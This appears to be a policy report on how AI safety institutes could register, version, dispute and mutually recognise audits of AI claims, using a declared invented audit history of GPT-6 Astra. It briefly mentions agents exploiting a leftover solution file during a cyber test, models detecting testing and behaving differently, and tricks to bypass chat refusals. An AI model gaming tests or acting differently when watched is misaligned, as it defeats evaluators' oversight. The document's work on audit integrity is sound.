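Everything after version 1.0 in this history is invented, including the faults. The numbering adapts the scheme that the Network recommends for test software. The first number changes when the claim or verdict changes, and the second changes for any smaller edit.

| Version | Date | Event | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | December 2026 | AISI publishes the record | Current |
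| 1.1 | February 2027 | The public GPT-6.2 Astra changes without notice | Current for the tested version only |
| 1.2 | March 2027 | AISI corrects the result for GPT-6 Astra | Current |
| 1.3 | May 2027 | A second institute gets a conflicting result for GPT-6.2 Astra | Part A disputed |
| 2.0 | September 2027 | AISI withdraws its finding | Withdrawn |

An institute can detect an unannounced model update only if it has earlier results to compare with. Suppose that on release day AISI gave the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra 200 short tasks, and it solved 160. AISI repeats the tasks every month, and in February the model solves 132. If nothing had changed, a gap that large would occur less than two times in a thousand.

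The threshold for an alarm has to be strict, because each monthly check is another chance for a false alarm. With the usual 5% threshold, an unchanged model would set off at least one false alarm in a year about 46% of the time, compared with about 6% with a 0.5% threshold.

The check shows that something changed but not what. OpenAI might have updated the model or tightened its filters, or the hosting might have got worse. The Network warns that provider changes are hard to detect from overall scores. AISI would ask OpenAI for an explanation and look at the change log in the system card. The November result is still true of the version AISI tested, so the verdict stays. Version 1.1 of the record adds a warning that nobody has repeated the test on the new version.

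A finding can also go out of date while the model stays the same. ISED gives the example of a test question asking who Canada's prime minister is, since the correct answer changes over time. For Zero Energy, success against a network from before September 2026 becomes less informative as companies install newer software updates, which is one reason for the review date.

**A corrected error.** In March, a search of the logs shows that in two of GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes, the agent found the password hash in a file left over from building the test network. Those two runs no longer count as evidence that the model can defeat the defences. Agents do find solution files this way, and the Network lists this among the shortcuts evaluators should look for.

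AISI could exclude the two runs, which gives 9 successes in 9 runs and an interval of 66–100%. It could also count them as failures, which gives 9 in 11, or 82%, with an interval of 48–98%. AISI should have chosen a rule before the test. If it did not, it should report both figures. Nine valid successes still support the claim, so only the second number of the version changes. The entry gives the old result, the new one and the reason for the change, and AISI emails the institutes that have cited version 1.0.

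**A conflicting second audit.** Some conflicts disappear when readers compare the test conditions. For example, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks, reports that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws, but that this did not extend to successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". AISI's 11 successes against a hardened network seem to contradict this.

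But "hardened" is not a fixed standard, and AISI's network had a faulty router and a disabled protection. The two findings belong in separate records, linked because they are also useful to read together. Irregular found that the model scored 52% on evasion, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If evasion here means avoiding detection, the absence of defenders in AISI's test may have mattered a great deal.

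Suppose that in May another institute rebuilds Zero Energy, corrects the router, and gets no successes in 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra. This suggests that the router error was decisive, but it does not contradict AISI's claim, which lists the error among its conditions. The second institute should open a new record for the corrected network.

In the invented history, the second institute keeps the router error, matches every other condition it knows of, and gets no successes. Chance cannot plausibly explain 12 out of 12 at one institute and none out of 12 at the other. Part A and the second institute's record both become "disputed". The registry should show both results in full rather than average them, because a 50% success rate would describe neither test. The institutes then compare logs, and if they can't agree, the registry's rules determine who decides.

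The comparison shows that AISI's scoring program accepted any password hash of the right length, even a wrong one. In this story, AISI saved only "pass" or "fail" and not the hashes that the models submitted, so it can't rescore the runs. It can no longer tell which successes were real for either model, so it withdraws the finding.

The verdict changes from "supported" to "undecidable" rather than "contradicted", because losing the evidence that a model can do something does not show that it cannot. An official who restricted the model because of version 1.0 should therefore not treat the withdrawal as proof that the model is harmless.

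An institute should withdraw a record only if it no longer stands behind the finding. If OpenAI stopped offering GPT-6.2 Astra, the record would still be a correct account of an old model. If AISI ran a better test, the old record would be marked "superseded", with a link to the new one.

### Keeping old versions readable

All five versions should remain available after the withdrawal. A bank that blocked the model in January 2027 may have to explain its decision to a regulator, and would need to show what the record contained at the time. Keeping old versions also makes it harder for anyone to change a verdict quietly under pressure. In September 2026, a journalist could trace the changes to GPT-6 Astra's published hallucination rate because archived copies of OpenAI's launch post existed. Readers of an official register shouldn't have to rely on someone else saving a copy.

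An append-only register accepts new entries but does not allow anyone to edit old ones. The usual way to enforce this is to give each entry a fingerprint that depends on the entry before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

Here H is the hash function that calculates the fingerprints, and hₙ is the fingerprint of entry n. If somebody changed "11 in 11" to "9 in 9" in version 1.0, the fingerprints of that version and all later ones would change. Anyone who had saved the latest fingerprint could see that it no longer matched. The institute also signs each entry with a secret digital key, so readers can check where it came from.

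This protection works only if someone else has a copy of the fingerprint. An institute that controlled both the register and the key could otherwise rewrite the whole chain and sign it again. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* therefore calls for another party to hold a checkpoint. The Network's members could save one another's latest fingerprints every Friday. That would expose later changes to anything entered before the most recent Friday, but an entry added on Monday and altered on Wednesday could still escape notice.

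Restricted material should stay outside the chain, with only its fingerprint inside, so that an institute can later delete a dangerous file without breaking the chain. If a restricted entry is just "yes" or "no", anyone can work out which by calculating the fingerprint of each and seeing which one matches. To prevent this, the institute should add a long random number to short entries before calculating their fingerprints, and keep that number secret.

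None of this guarantees that an entry is true. In the invented history, the faulty scores would have had valid signatures from December to September. The signatures would show that AISI had published the scores and that nobody had altered them since, but only the logs and a second test could reveal the error.

An intact chain can also be incomplete, because an audit that nobody entered leaves no trace in it. An "in progress" entry reveals an audit that the institute later abandons, but only if the institute opened the entry. Finding an audit with no entry would require a list from another source, such as the developer's record of which institutes received access to its models and when.

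## Who should run a registry

Somebody has to keep a register online, pay for it and decide who may write in it. The Network's members could arrange this in three ways:

- A central registry, where one organisation receives every record and the evidence behind it.
- Linked national registers, which each government runs under its own law. Common identifiers let a reader find the British and Singaporean records of the same claim.
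- A shared index, where all the institutes put short public entries on one list and keep the evidence themselves.

Other fields have tried something close to each design.

### A central host: the OECD and the Hiroshima code

In 2023 the G7 countries agreed on a voluntary code of conduct, named after that year's summit in Hiroshima, for developers of advanced AI. Companies answer 39 questions about how they follow it, and the OECD, a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries, publishes the answers. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reviews the 24 reports companies had submitted by late November 2025.

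The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen described the whole company, ten mixed company policy with details of particular models, and only one focused on specific models. The G7 wanted the framework to make companies easier to compare, but Bogen and colleagues found that its flexibility limited comparison and that its intended audience was unclear. They also recommend stronger checks on the information, since the companies write the reports themselves.

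The OECD's hosting arrangement would suit AI audits. The OECD publishes reports without judging them, and organisations from eight countries have been willing to take part. They might be less willing if it also published judgements. University of Tokyo researchers, who interviewed 11 participants, met objections when they proposed scoring or ranking the reports. The questionnaire would work badly for audits, because a claim record needs fixed fields and a specific model version.

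### Linked registers: clinical trials

A drug trial that recruits patients in several countries can have several public records, because each country has its own registration rules. WHO's *Unambiguous trial identification* explains that these records may give different titles or countries of recruitment, and that some may be more up to date than others. WHO therefore runs a search platform that links the records with the help of a Universal Trial Number. The platform does not register trials. PAHO (2024), WHO's regional office for the Americas, describes it as a compilation of standard data from other registers, including those of the United States, China, Iran and Cuba.

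Under the conditions in WHO (2009), a national trial register can never remove a trial. It must keep a public trail of changes, offer free searches and supply the standard data in English. A non-profit body must manage it with government support. If the register closes, its records must go to another suitable register. It needs access to a database but doesn't have to build its own.

AI institutes could adopt most of these conditions unchanged. For example, the condition on databases would let Kenya run a full register on Singapore's software.

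Leading medical journals refuse to publish trials that researchers failed to register in advance, but AI developers face no comparable penalty, so the incentive to register would not carry over to AI audits. Trial registration also mostly describes a study's design, while an audit record contains a verdict that a developer or another government may dispute. WHO's platform can link two records of the same trial, but it does not determine which is correct.

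### A shared list: software vulnerabilities

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system gives each publicly known software flaw a number, so that people know they are discussing the same one. CVE-2004-2761, for instance, concerns a cryptographic method that became unsafe as computers got faster. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) let many organisations assign numbers, including software companies, researchers and national response teams. Each of these organisations has a published scope.

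The organisation with the most suitable scope, often the software's maker, gets the first chance to number a flaw. If the flaw is already public and that organisation declines or stays silent for 72 hours, a supervising body called a "root" decides whether the flaw is real. If it is, the root has another organisation number it within 72 hours of learning of the refusal. The result is close to a shared index of short public records, with the fuller account usually kept on the maker's or researcher's own site.

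Although many organisations assign the numbers, the system depends on one contract. MITRE, an American non-profit, runs the system with money from the US cybersecurity agency, CISA. In April 2025 MITRE disclosed that the contract was about to lapse. The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE* reported that CISA used an option to extend the $57.8 million contract for 11 months.

The scare lasted about a day, but rivals appeared in that time. According to The Stack's *CVE board member launches new CVE Foundation after MITRE crisis*, one board member announced a new foundation to take over the work, and Luxembourg's incident response centre launched a decentralised numbering system. In The Register, Lyons quoted the founder of the security company Bugcrowd, who warned that "split-standards" would defeat the purpose of having one number for each flaw.

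CISA and MITRE have since renegotiated their contract. In *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis*, Brumfield cites sources who believe CVE now has a protected line in CISA's budget. According to daily.dev's summary of her article, even CVE board members know little about the new contract, and the EU has launched its own vulnerability database.

AI institutes could copy the scopes, the deadlines and the short public record. They should be more careful about letting makers record entries about their own products, because a developer that marks its own safety claim as "supported" is promoting its product, not admitting something against its interest as a company does when it assigns a number to a flaw.

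A flaw is also easier to record than most safety claims, because one working attack is enough to prove it exists. The CVE rules advise against numbering flaws in products that were never public, but institutes often test models before release.

A claim registry would overlap a little with the CVE system. The CVE rules forbid organisations from refusing to assign a number merely because the product uses AI, so a flaw that lets strangers read other people's chats could already get one. A trick for getting past a chat model's refusals probably would not, because the rules generally exclude ways around defences that are widely known to be imperfect. The registry could link to the CVE record for the chat leak but would need its own record of the trick.

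### Comparing the designs

| | Central registry | Linked national registers | Shared index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | One breach could expose every institute's evidence | A breach exposes one country's evidence | A breach at an institute exposes its evidence; the index holds only public entries |
| Cost | A new organisation with secure storage | Up to ten databases, though members can share software | One small database, plus storage the institutes already have |
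| Legal responsibility | The host must have the right to hold foreign secrets | Each register answers to its own law | Each institute answers for its entries, and the host for publishing them |
| A member leaves | Serious if it is the host or main funder | Its register may stop supplying data | Its public entries survive in copies, but others may lose access to its evidence |
| Search | Easiest | Hard without a common portal | Easy for public entries |

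Splitting the evidence among ten stores, each as secure as a single central one, makes a breach in a given year more likely, but each breach exposes only a tenth of the material. The average loss is the same, and the worst likely loss is much smaller. A central host might be able to afford better security, but it would also be a more attractive target.

The law is a bigger obstacle to a central registry. American trade secrets law and the EU's AI Act restrict what institutes can send abroad, so the host would have to negotiate for much of the evidence. The registry might end up with only the public records, in which case it would offer no more than a shared index but need a larger staff.

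In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a much stronger central body. His International AI Agency would grow out of the Network, monitor whether countries regulate advanced AI properly, and eventually inspect data centres. Countries would join partly because only those that complied could import the most advanced chips. He expects such institutions to take years or decades to build.

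An agency like that could insist on access, which no registry can do. But *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) points out that nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, while tests of an AI model cannot prove that it lacks an ability. An international agency's verdict could therefore carry more authority than its evidence justified. Members could also still leave a treaty. North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, which requires only 90 days' notice, in 2003.

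Linked registers fit the differences in national law best. Vishwarupe and colleagues expect that the EU could use their audit protocol as evidence before a model's release, while the United States would treat it as a voluntary reference. A "supported" verdict could then have legal weight only in the EU, and separate registers would make that difference clear.

Separate registers are awkward to search, though. Linking ten registers to one another takes 45 connections (10 × 9 / 2), compared with ten if each connects to a common list. A shared search also depends on every member continuing to send data. The United States finished leaving WHO in January 2026, as BioWorld's *US completes withdrawal from WHO* (2026) reported. If the American trial register stopped supplying WHO's search platform, its records would still be on its own site, but a search of the platform would miss new American trials.

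The shared index is the best choice for the institutes. It costs little, leaves sensitive material where it is, and can start with two or three members. Its main weakness is that access to the evidence depends on the institute that holds it. If US CAISI left, its entries would remain, but others might not be able to see the logs behind them. The index should then mark those entries "evidence unavailable", and officials should give them less weight.

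Britain already coordinates the Network, so it is the obvious first host. The OECD could take over later, although Kenya and Singapore don't belong to it and would need an equal say. At least two members besides the host should hold full copies of the index. The members should agree in advance which of them would take over if the host failed, because copies alone could leave them with several competing successors.

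### Registries of models and of safety cases

A claim registry is one of several kinds of AI registry that researchers have proposed. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that each government keep a confidential database of the most advanced models. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a registry of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use.

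| | Model registry | Safety-case registry | Claim registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of an entry | A model and its developer | A system in a particular use | One claim and one audit of it |
| Main contents | Size, training data and computing power, hardware, security, the developer's test results | Claims, the reasoning behind them, and evidence | The claim, test conditions, verdict and restrictions |
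| Who supplies it | The developer, before release | The developer or system owner, after outside validation | The auditor |
| Main readers | The government | Agencies and oversight bodies | Anyone, for the public fields |

An official could use a model registry to look up who built the March version of the invented chat model and how much computing power went into training it. A bank that used the model as a customer assistant might file a safety case, arguing that the model's refusals, the bank's filters and its staff's monitoring together keep the risk acceptable. The claim record about refusals would be one piece of evidence for that argument. If the institute later withdrew the record, the bank would know which part of its argument to revisit.

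McKernon and colleagues propose a registry that governments would enforce by fining developers a percentage of their annual turnover for failing to register. Businesses would also have to check that any advanced model they used was on the list. A claim index could then link to an official entry for each model. However, developers would only have to review their entries twice a year, and a commercial model can change much more often than that.

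The safety-case registry that Lee and colleagues envisage would hold verified cases, so a case that failed validation might not be recorded. A claim index should include contradicted claims as well as supported ones. Otherwise, developers could keep trying until they passed.

### Who may write entries

Institutes should enter their work directly in the index, and private auditors should enter theirs through an institute. WHO's *ICTRP Registry Network* describes a similar arrangement for "partner" registers, which need no government backing and may be run for profit. Each partner must be affiliated with an approved register, and WHO does not take data directly from partners. A national register is responsible for the quality of its partners.

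The UK institute might sponsor an entry from a company that tests models, after checking that the company had completed every field and disclosed its conflicts of interest. The institute would not have to endorse the company's verdict. To stop auditors from looking for the least demanding sponsor, the index could limit each auditor to one sponsor and publish the sponsor's name.

Developers should be able to enter the exact wording of their claims, report new versions and reply to audits. They should not be able to enter a favourable verdict, but the index could accept a developer's admission that its claim had failed. Similarly, under the CVE rules, other organisations should normally accept a maker's finding that its product has a flaw.

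Institutes should also be able to record that a developer refused access. Rost notes that nothing requires anyone to tell the British public or Parliament when this happens. An institute that relies on developers' goodwill might hesitate to record a refusal, so the members should make these entries compulsory.

### Numbering claims and models

The developer could have the first chance to number the claims in its system card. If it didn't number them within, say, ten working days of release, the first institute to audit a claim would number it. For an unreleased model, the institute would reserve a number privately and publish it later.

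Reserved numbers could also reveal some abandoned audits. Under the CVE Program's rules, an organisation must formally reject any number it reserved but never used. If institutes had to reserve a number before testing and account for it within a year, an audit that a developer cut short would leave at least a cancelled number in the registry. An institute could still break the rule and start testing without a number.

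Two institutes may unknowingly assign different numbers to the same claim. The CVE system merges duplicates and rejects the redundant number. In a claim index, it would be safer to keep both numbers and link them, since a ministry may already have cited either one in a decision.

Numbering the model itself is harder. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) argues that a security claim makes sense only if its identifier leads everyone to the same configuration of the system. The paper writes this as a function

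r: I → S ∪ {⊥}

where I is the set of identifiers, S is the set of possible configurations, and ⊥ means that the identifier leads nowhere. An audit of a device's built-in software can use a digital fingerprint of the file. Models that run on a company's servers usually have nothing equivalent, because the company can change the system behind a name without telling anyone.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* proposes checking whether a deployed agent is the documented one by comparing identifiers for its model, its tool descriptions, and each of its controls, such as a step that requires human approval. The paper notes that NIST's documentation guidance so far covers only datasets and models. Until developers publish such identifiers, many entries in the index will have to include the warning "version not confirmed".

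### Who hears disputes

The CVE Program's *CVE Record Dispute Policy* sends a complaint first to the organisation that wrote the record. If the two sides can't agree, the complaint can go up through the supervising bodies to the top council. When a complaint is valid but the author refuses to change the record, a backup organisation adds the tag "disputed". Anyone in the programme who displays the record must show the tag and the explanation.

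Suppose the chat model's developer argues that two of the six harmful answers contained nothing a beginner could use. The institute would first reconsider those two answers. If it stood by its grading, a panel of two uninvolved institutes and an outside specialist could read the answers on the institute's premises. If the panel found the objection reasonable, the index would tag the record and include both sides' explanations. The panel should reject weak objections, or developers would dispute every unfavourable finding.

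The panel should not rewrite the verdict. If it did, it would become the author of an audit it had not carried out, and it would be unclear who was legally responsible for the result.

A private company could help run such a system. The software company Red Hat has a supervisory role in CVE, and its backup numbering body can add "disputed" tags when told to. But private AI auditors should not sit on the panels, because the developers in a dispute may be their clients.

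A different group should write the rules for audits. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) argues that industry-led standards lack credibility and that fixed standards quickly go out of date. It proposes an independent board that would keep revising the standards, as similar bodies do in accounting and aviation. It also warns that industry can capture regulators and standards. A partial protection would be to announce rule changes in advance, invite comments, and never apply the changes to existing records, as CVE does.

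### Who pays

No one has published an estimate of what a registry would cost. CVE's costs are a poor guide because it handles tens of thousands of software flaws a year, while the institutes might produce a few dozen claim records. If three staff and the necessary software cost $600,000 a year, ten institutes splitting the cost equally would each pay $60,000, or 0.6% of a $10 million annual budget.

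Sharing the cost in proportion to budgets could repeat CVE's mistake of relying on one main funder, though it sounds fairer. If the UK institute had a budget of $80 million and the other nine had $10 million each, the UK would pay 47% of the total. A 25% cap would reduce its share to $150,000 a year and leave the others paying $50,000 each. If the UK then withdrew, a reserve of $600,000 could replace its contribution for four years.

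The members should publish the funding agreement so that everyone can see a gap well before the money runs out. The index costs so little that taking money from developers, who could easily afford it, isn't worth the influence it would give them over the index.

### Authority without computers

In the published joint tests, the institutes that led also ran the models. A registry could repeat this pattern if rerunning a test were the only way to influence its record. Members should therefore give each institute some powers that don't depend on equipment: an equal vote on the rules, a turn on dispute panels, and the right to request an audit of a claim that matters in its country.

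The most useful power would be control over a finding's stated coverage. No record could state that a finding applied to Kiswahili, for example, until the Kenyan institute had approved the translated requests and checked a sample of the grades. If the institute didn't respond within 15 working days, the record could go ahead with the label "Kiswahili not reviewed". The Kenyan institute could then stop the institutes in London or Singapore from overstating a result, without delaying the rest of the audit.

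Lack of computing power is also less of a barrier than it sounds. Sending 300 short requests to a commercial chat model would probably cost a few dollars. Even the UK institute's 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on its hardest cyber test cost only about $2,000 in model use. Building the test network and getting early access to the model are much harder. The larger institutes could help by running a colleague's test unchanged on their own systems and returning the complete logs.

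Free software helps too. Rost credits the UK institute's Inspect with giving countries a shared ability to test, even where they don't share authority, but warns that tools offer only partial protection without an institution that can act on the findings. Manheim and colleagues give another reason to include smaller members in the rule-making, noting that in medicine, inconsistent national standards have done the most harm in low- and middle-income countries.

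### Has American withdrawal left the Network nominal?

In April 2026, Rost described the Network's coordinating role as "increasingly nominal" because the United States had withdrawn from joint testing. If he is right, there is little point in designing a registry for ten members.

The evidence on testing partly supports him. The United States did not take part in the last published joint testing exercise, on AI agents, but the exercise went ahead without it.

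Rost's description is hard to defend on methods. US CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting of December 2025, and NIST reported that the resulting consensus reflected many of US CAISI's efforts. Its draft guide to benchmark tests shaped the Network's guidance of July 2026, published after Rost's paper. American and British staff also worked together on a 2026 paper about analysing test logs.

The Network is therefore working actively to agree on how to test, but it has recently published very little joint testing. So US CAISI could be a valuable partner in designing the registry's format but contribute few records, especially since it no longer releases its reports on particular systems. It could start by entering the dates and subjects of its audits and marking the verdicts "withheld". The other members should make sure the index is useful without American entries.

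### Could China take part?

China is not a member of the Network. Belfield wrote in 2024 that China had committed to creating a comparable institute and that several bodies might fill the role. Full membership looks unlikely while NIST lists countering "authoritarian influence" among the American aims in the Network. Having the OECD host the registry might add another barrier, because its Hiroshima reports are open only to organisations in countries that belong to certain groups or follow its AI recommendation, which appears to exclude Chinese developers.

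A narrower arrangement can work, as it does in medicine. The Chinese and American trial registers both supply data to WHO's platform, and neither government has to show the other confidential files. New registers can also join in stages. According to EMA's *Clinical Trials Information System designated as WHO primary registry*, the EU's system began supplying data in May 2023, before it became a primary registry.

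China could take part in the claim index at the public level. Its officials will be able to read the public entries anyway, so those entries should contain nothing that would be dangerous for China to know. A Chinese institute could also submit entries under the same conditions as everyone else. Its first entries should cover tests of models that anyone can download, because other institutes could rerun those tests without asking Beijing or the developer for access.

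Members might worry that a Chinese institute would approve Chinese models too readily. American, British and French institutes could also face pressure to favor their own countries' companies, so the index should label every audit in which the institute and the developer are from the same country.

The institutes' agreements with developers would probably forbid sending restricted evidence to Beijing. An exception might be an urgent warning about a widely used model, with the method left out.

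## When one institute may rely on another's audit

An official who finds another institute's audit in a registry still has to decide how much to rely on it. Relying on an audit means using it in place of some or all of one's own work. No member of the Network has promised to rely on another's audits, so the best guides are fields where governments already rely on each other's work.

### Four degrees of reliance

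Suppose Singapore's institute receives the British audit, which found that the invented chat model gives real help with 2% of hacking requests in English. The institute could just read the result. It could use the result to choose its own tests, for instance by focusing on Malay. It could accept the result in place of an English test it would otherwise have run. Singapore's government could also give the audit legal effect, perhaps by letting banks buy only models with a supported claim.

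The more an institute relies on another's audit, the more damage a mistake in that audit does, so each greater degree of reliance needs stronger support. The requirements below are inferences from other fields.

| Use of the audit | Competence of the auditor | Comparability | Access to evidence | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading it | Known identity and interests | The reader knows the claim and conditions | The public record | The reader's own, and small |
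| Choosing one's own tests | Some record with this kind of test | Same property; the version may differ | A summary of the method and the failures | The second institute answers for what it leaves untested |
| Replacing a test | Results that others have matched on shared tests | Same version, conditions and purpose | A right to inspect logs and rerun a sample | An agreement on who corrects errors and who warns users |
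| Giving it legal effect | Formal assessment, repeated regularly | A standard that a regulator or court can apply | Full evidence for the regulator, and for an appeal | A law that settles who decides and who pays for mistakes |

A single report can support several of these uses. Under a shared audit programme for medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts another body's audit in place of its own routine inspection. For devices that contain a drug, the FDA still does its own inspection but may use the audit to decide what to look at. Canada requires a certificate from the programme before it will license most kinds of device, according to FDA's *Medical Device Single Audit Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2022).

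### National measurement institutes

Every industrial country has an institute that keeps its measurement standards, such as those for mass, voltage and time. In 1999 the directors of these institutes began signing an arrangement to recognise each other's standards and calibration certificates. By 2021 it covered 258 institutes, according to BIPM's *Revised CIPM MRA documents* (2021).

The founding text, CIPM's *Mutual recognition of national measurement standards and of calibration and measurement certificates* (1999), rests recognition mainly on "key comparisons", in which several institutes measure the same quantity and a committee sets a reference value from the results. Each institute's standing is its deviation from that value,

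dᵢ = xᵢ − x_ref

published with a 95% uncertainty. If an institute finds a test weight 40 micrograms heavier than the reference value, and the uncertainty of that deviation is 50 micrograms, the result is consistent with the reference. If the uncertainty is only 20 micrograms, something is wrong.

When a significant deviation persists, the public database records it. The institute can then withdraw the affected service or publish a larger uncertainty for it. This is a sensible way to handle failure because the institute stays in the arrangement and its customers learn which of its certificates to trust less.

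Recognition covers only the quantities and ranges listed for each institute, so recognition for weighing one kilogram doesn't extend to weighing a tonne. BIPM's *Overview and implementation of the CIPM MRA* (2023) describes two rounds of peer review before a capability is listed, first by institutes in the same region and then by other regions. Peers also review each institute's quality system at least every five years, and may visit the institute.

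The arrangement creates no binding legal obligations. It commits the institutes that sign it but not necessarily their countries' regulators, and the institute that made a measurement remains entirely responsible for it. An institute may recognise the others' standards without recognising their certificates. Most AI institutes could sign a similar arrangement without new legislation, which makes it a more realistic model than a treaty.

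### Security products

The Common Criteria are shared rules for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls and smart cards. A laboratory evaluates the product, and a national body issues the certificate. The other member governments accept that certificate under a recognition arrangement whose current text dates from 2014.

A country can join as an issuer of certificates or only as a consumer of them. Before a new national body may issue recognised certificates, existing members observe it at work on a real product. Peers then reassess it periodically, and it can lose its standing as an issuer if it no longer meets the requirements. Britain stopped issuing certificates in 2019 but still accepts those of other members, so a government with good technical staff may reasonably choose to rely on other members' certificates.

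The members limit recognition by the depth of the evaluation, which ranges from level 1 to level 7. Recognition normally stops at level 2, or at level 4 where the members have agreed on a detailed specification for that type of product. *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, from Germany's security agency BSI, explains that members recognise a more demanding certificate only up to the limit. A German certificate at level 5 may therefore count abroad as level 2. Governments can also decline to recognise a certificate if doing so would conflict with their own law.

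AI institutes could adopt this limit too. They might accept each other's simple automated tests, where a fault is fairly easy to find, but repeat any work that depends on expert judgement or secret evidence.

### Medical devices

Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP), one audit of a manufacturer serves regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States. The auditors are mostly private firms, and they examine the manufacturer's quality system, meaning its procedures for designing devices, making them and handling complaints. They audit each manufacturer every year and grade any failings from 1 to 5.

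The regulators check the auditors on a four-year cycle with annual assessments. They also observe some audits, without coaching the auditors or collecting information for them, and judge only whether the firm audited properly, not whether the manufacturer passed. Another AI institute could likewise send someone to watch a British cyber test, which would be an easy way to learn how far to trust the next one.

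The international forum of device regulators (IMDRF, 2021) sets out how to grade an auditor's own failings and when to end its recognition. Regulators can also narrow what an auditor may do, and the auditor can appeal (IMDRF, *Overview of Auditing Organization Assessment and Recognition Decision Related Processes*, 2014). The five countries recognize auditors jointly, so an auditor that loses recognition loses it in all of them.

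The regulators share the audit, but each makes its own decisions. The FDA still does its own inspections when it has a specific concern. Japan can excuse a factory from an on-site inspection but may visit anyway after reading the report. If a manufacturer failed its last Brazilian inspection, Brazil ignores MDSAP reports on it until it passes a new inspection. AI institutes would probably find this arrangement easier to agree on than a promise to accept each other's verdicts.

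All ten of the Network's jurisdictions already take part in MDSAP in some form. FDA's *Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP)* lists Britain, Singapore and the EU (which covers France) as observers, and Kenya and South Korea as affiliates. Affiliates use the audits but have no vote. According to FDA's *MDSAP Roles and Responsibilities* (2024), they also have no access to the shared database and must ask manufacturers for the reports. An affiliate needs three years before it can apply to become an observer, and an observer needs another two years before it can apply for full membership. A full member should have at least two full-time staff to assess auditors, which would be 8% of the workforce at an AI institute of 25 people.

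The staged entry is useful because a new member can benefit before it can contribute. But an AI arrangement shouldn't copy the rule on reports, because if Kenya's institute could get an audit only from the developer, the developer would decide which audits the institute saw.

### Where the comparison breaks down

All three systems deal with things that usually change slowly, such as standard weights and factory procedures. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that an accurate conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, and recommends that findings lapse automatically when their main assumptions fail. Suppose there is a 10% chance each month that a developer changes a model enough to make an audit out of date. After six months, the chance that the audit still describes the model is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. A five-year review cycle would therefore be far too slow for the audit's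 findings, although it might be suitable for reviewing the institute that produced them.

Test methods are also unsettled. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites the UK institute's 2024 statement that evaluations could not certify that a system is safe. Models have improved greatly since then, but it is still hard to prove that a hazard is absent. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

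The older systems also had far more practice. When the measurement institutes started in 1999, they already had comparisons going back to about 1988, and by 2016 they had registered almost 1,400, according to CIPM's *Recommendations from the Working Group on the Implementation and Operation* (2016). MDSAP began with a three-year pilot. By contrast, the Network has published three joint exercises. Skill is also uneven. World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries from public information and found most of them weaker in technical evaluation and verification than in setting up institutions.

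These differences mean that AI institutes cannot recognise each other's audits in general, but they may still be able to recognise particular kinds of test. Members could keep a public list of what each institute has shown it can do, such as "automated English benchmarks" or "grading answers in Kiswahili". They could test those abilities by all measuring the same downloadable model.

The maths scores from the 2024 pilot show how this might work. If the middle score of 94.8% is the reference, the US score was 1.6 points above it and Singapore's was 4.9 points below. Singapore found its software fault and corrected the score. If it had not, under the measurement institutes' rule it would have had to stop offering that test to others or state an uncertainty of perhaps 5 points.

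An agreed value can still be wrong. The CIPM accepts that one institute's measurement may be more accurate than the reference value, so someone should check the reference runs by hand.

### Where reliance could count in law

Neither the EU nor the United States has publicly committed itself to accepting a foreign institute's audit of a general-purpose model.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave. The Code of Practice asks its signatories to bring in qualified independent evaluators as well, with some exceptions. A foreign institute's audit could be useful evidence, but the EU AI Office would still decide whether the developer had complied. The Office can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, but they work on its behalf, and appointing them does not oblige it to accept a foreign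 institute's verdict.

The Act allows bodies outside the EU to assess certain high-risk AI systems, such as some used in medical devices, if they meet the Act's requirements and their country has an agreement with the EU. This provision doesn't cover general-purpose models, but it gives negotiators a precedent in the same law for recognizing foreign assessments.

The American position is harder to establish. Reddy (2026) describes in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* how the executive order of June 2026 directed national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities. Developers could then voluntarily submit an unreleased model for a ruling on whether the framework covered it. Within weeks the government had used the system to shape the release terms of two leading models. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, calls the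 framework voluntary "in name only" in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). A Lawfare analysis of October 2026 also describes the result as licensing in practice.

Because the framework is unpublished, outsiders can't check whether it gives any weight to foreign audits. It probably gives them little. A foreign institute can't reproduce a classified benchmark without clearance, and the autumn dispute over the UK institute's access suggests that the US government puts its own reviews first. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes a system of case-by-case interventions without clear rules, which could let officials take a British finding seriously in one case and ignore it in the next.

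For now, a foreign audit can influence a legal decision in either place but can't replace a domestic audit. A developer that hopes to avoid a second audit should get the regulator's written agreement before paying for the first.

### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager and colleagues, 2023) proposes a more ambitious plan. Countries would agree on minimum standards for regulating AI, and a new international organisation would certify the jurisdictions that enforced them, instead of judging every model itself. Members would refuse to import products that incorporate AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could refuse to sell those jurisdictions the specialised chips needed to build AI. The plan is based on civil aviation, where an international organisation audits how governments oversee their airlines.

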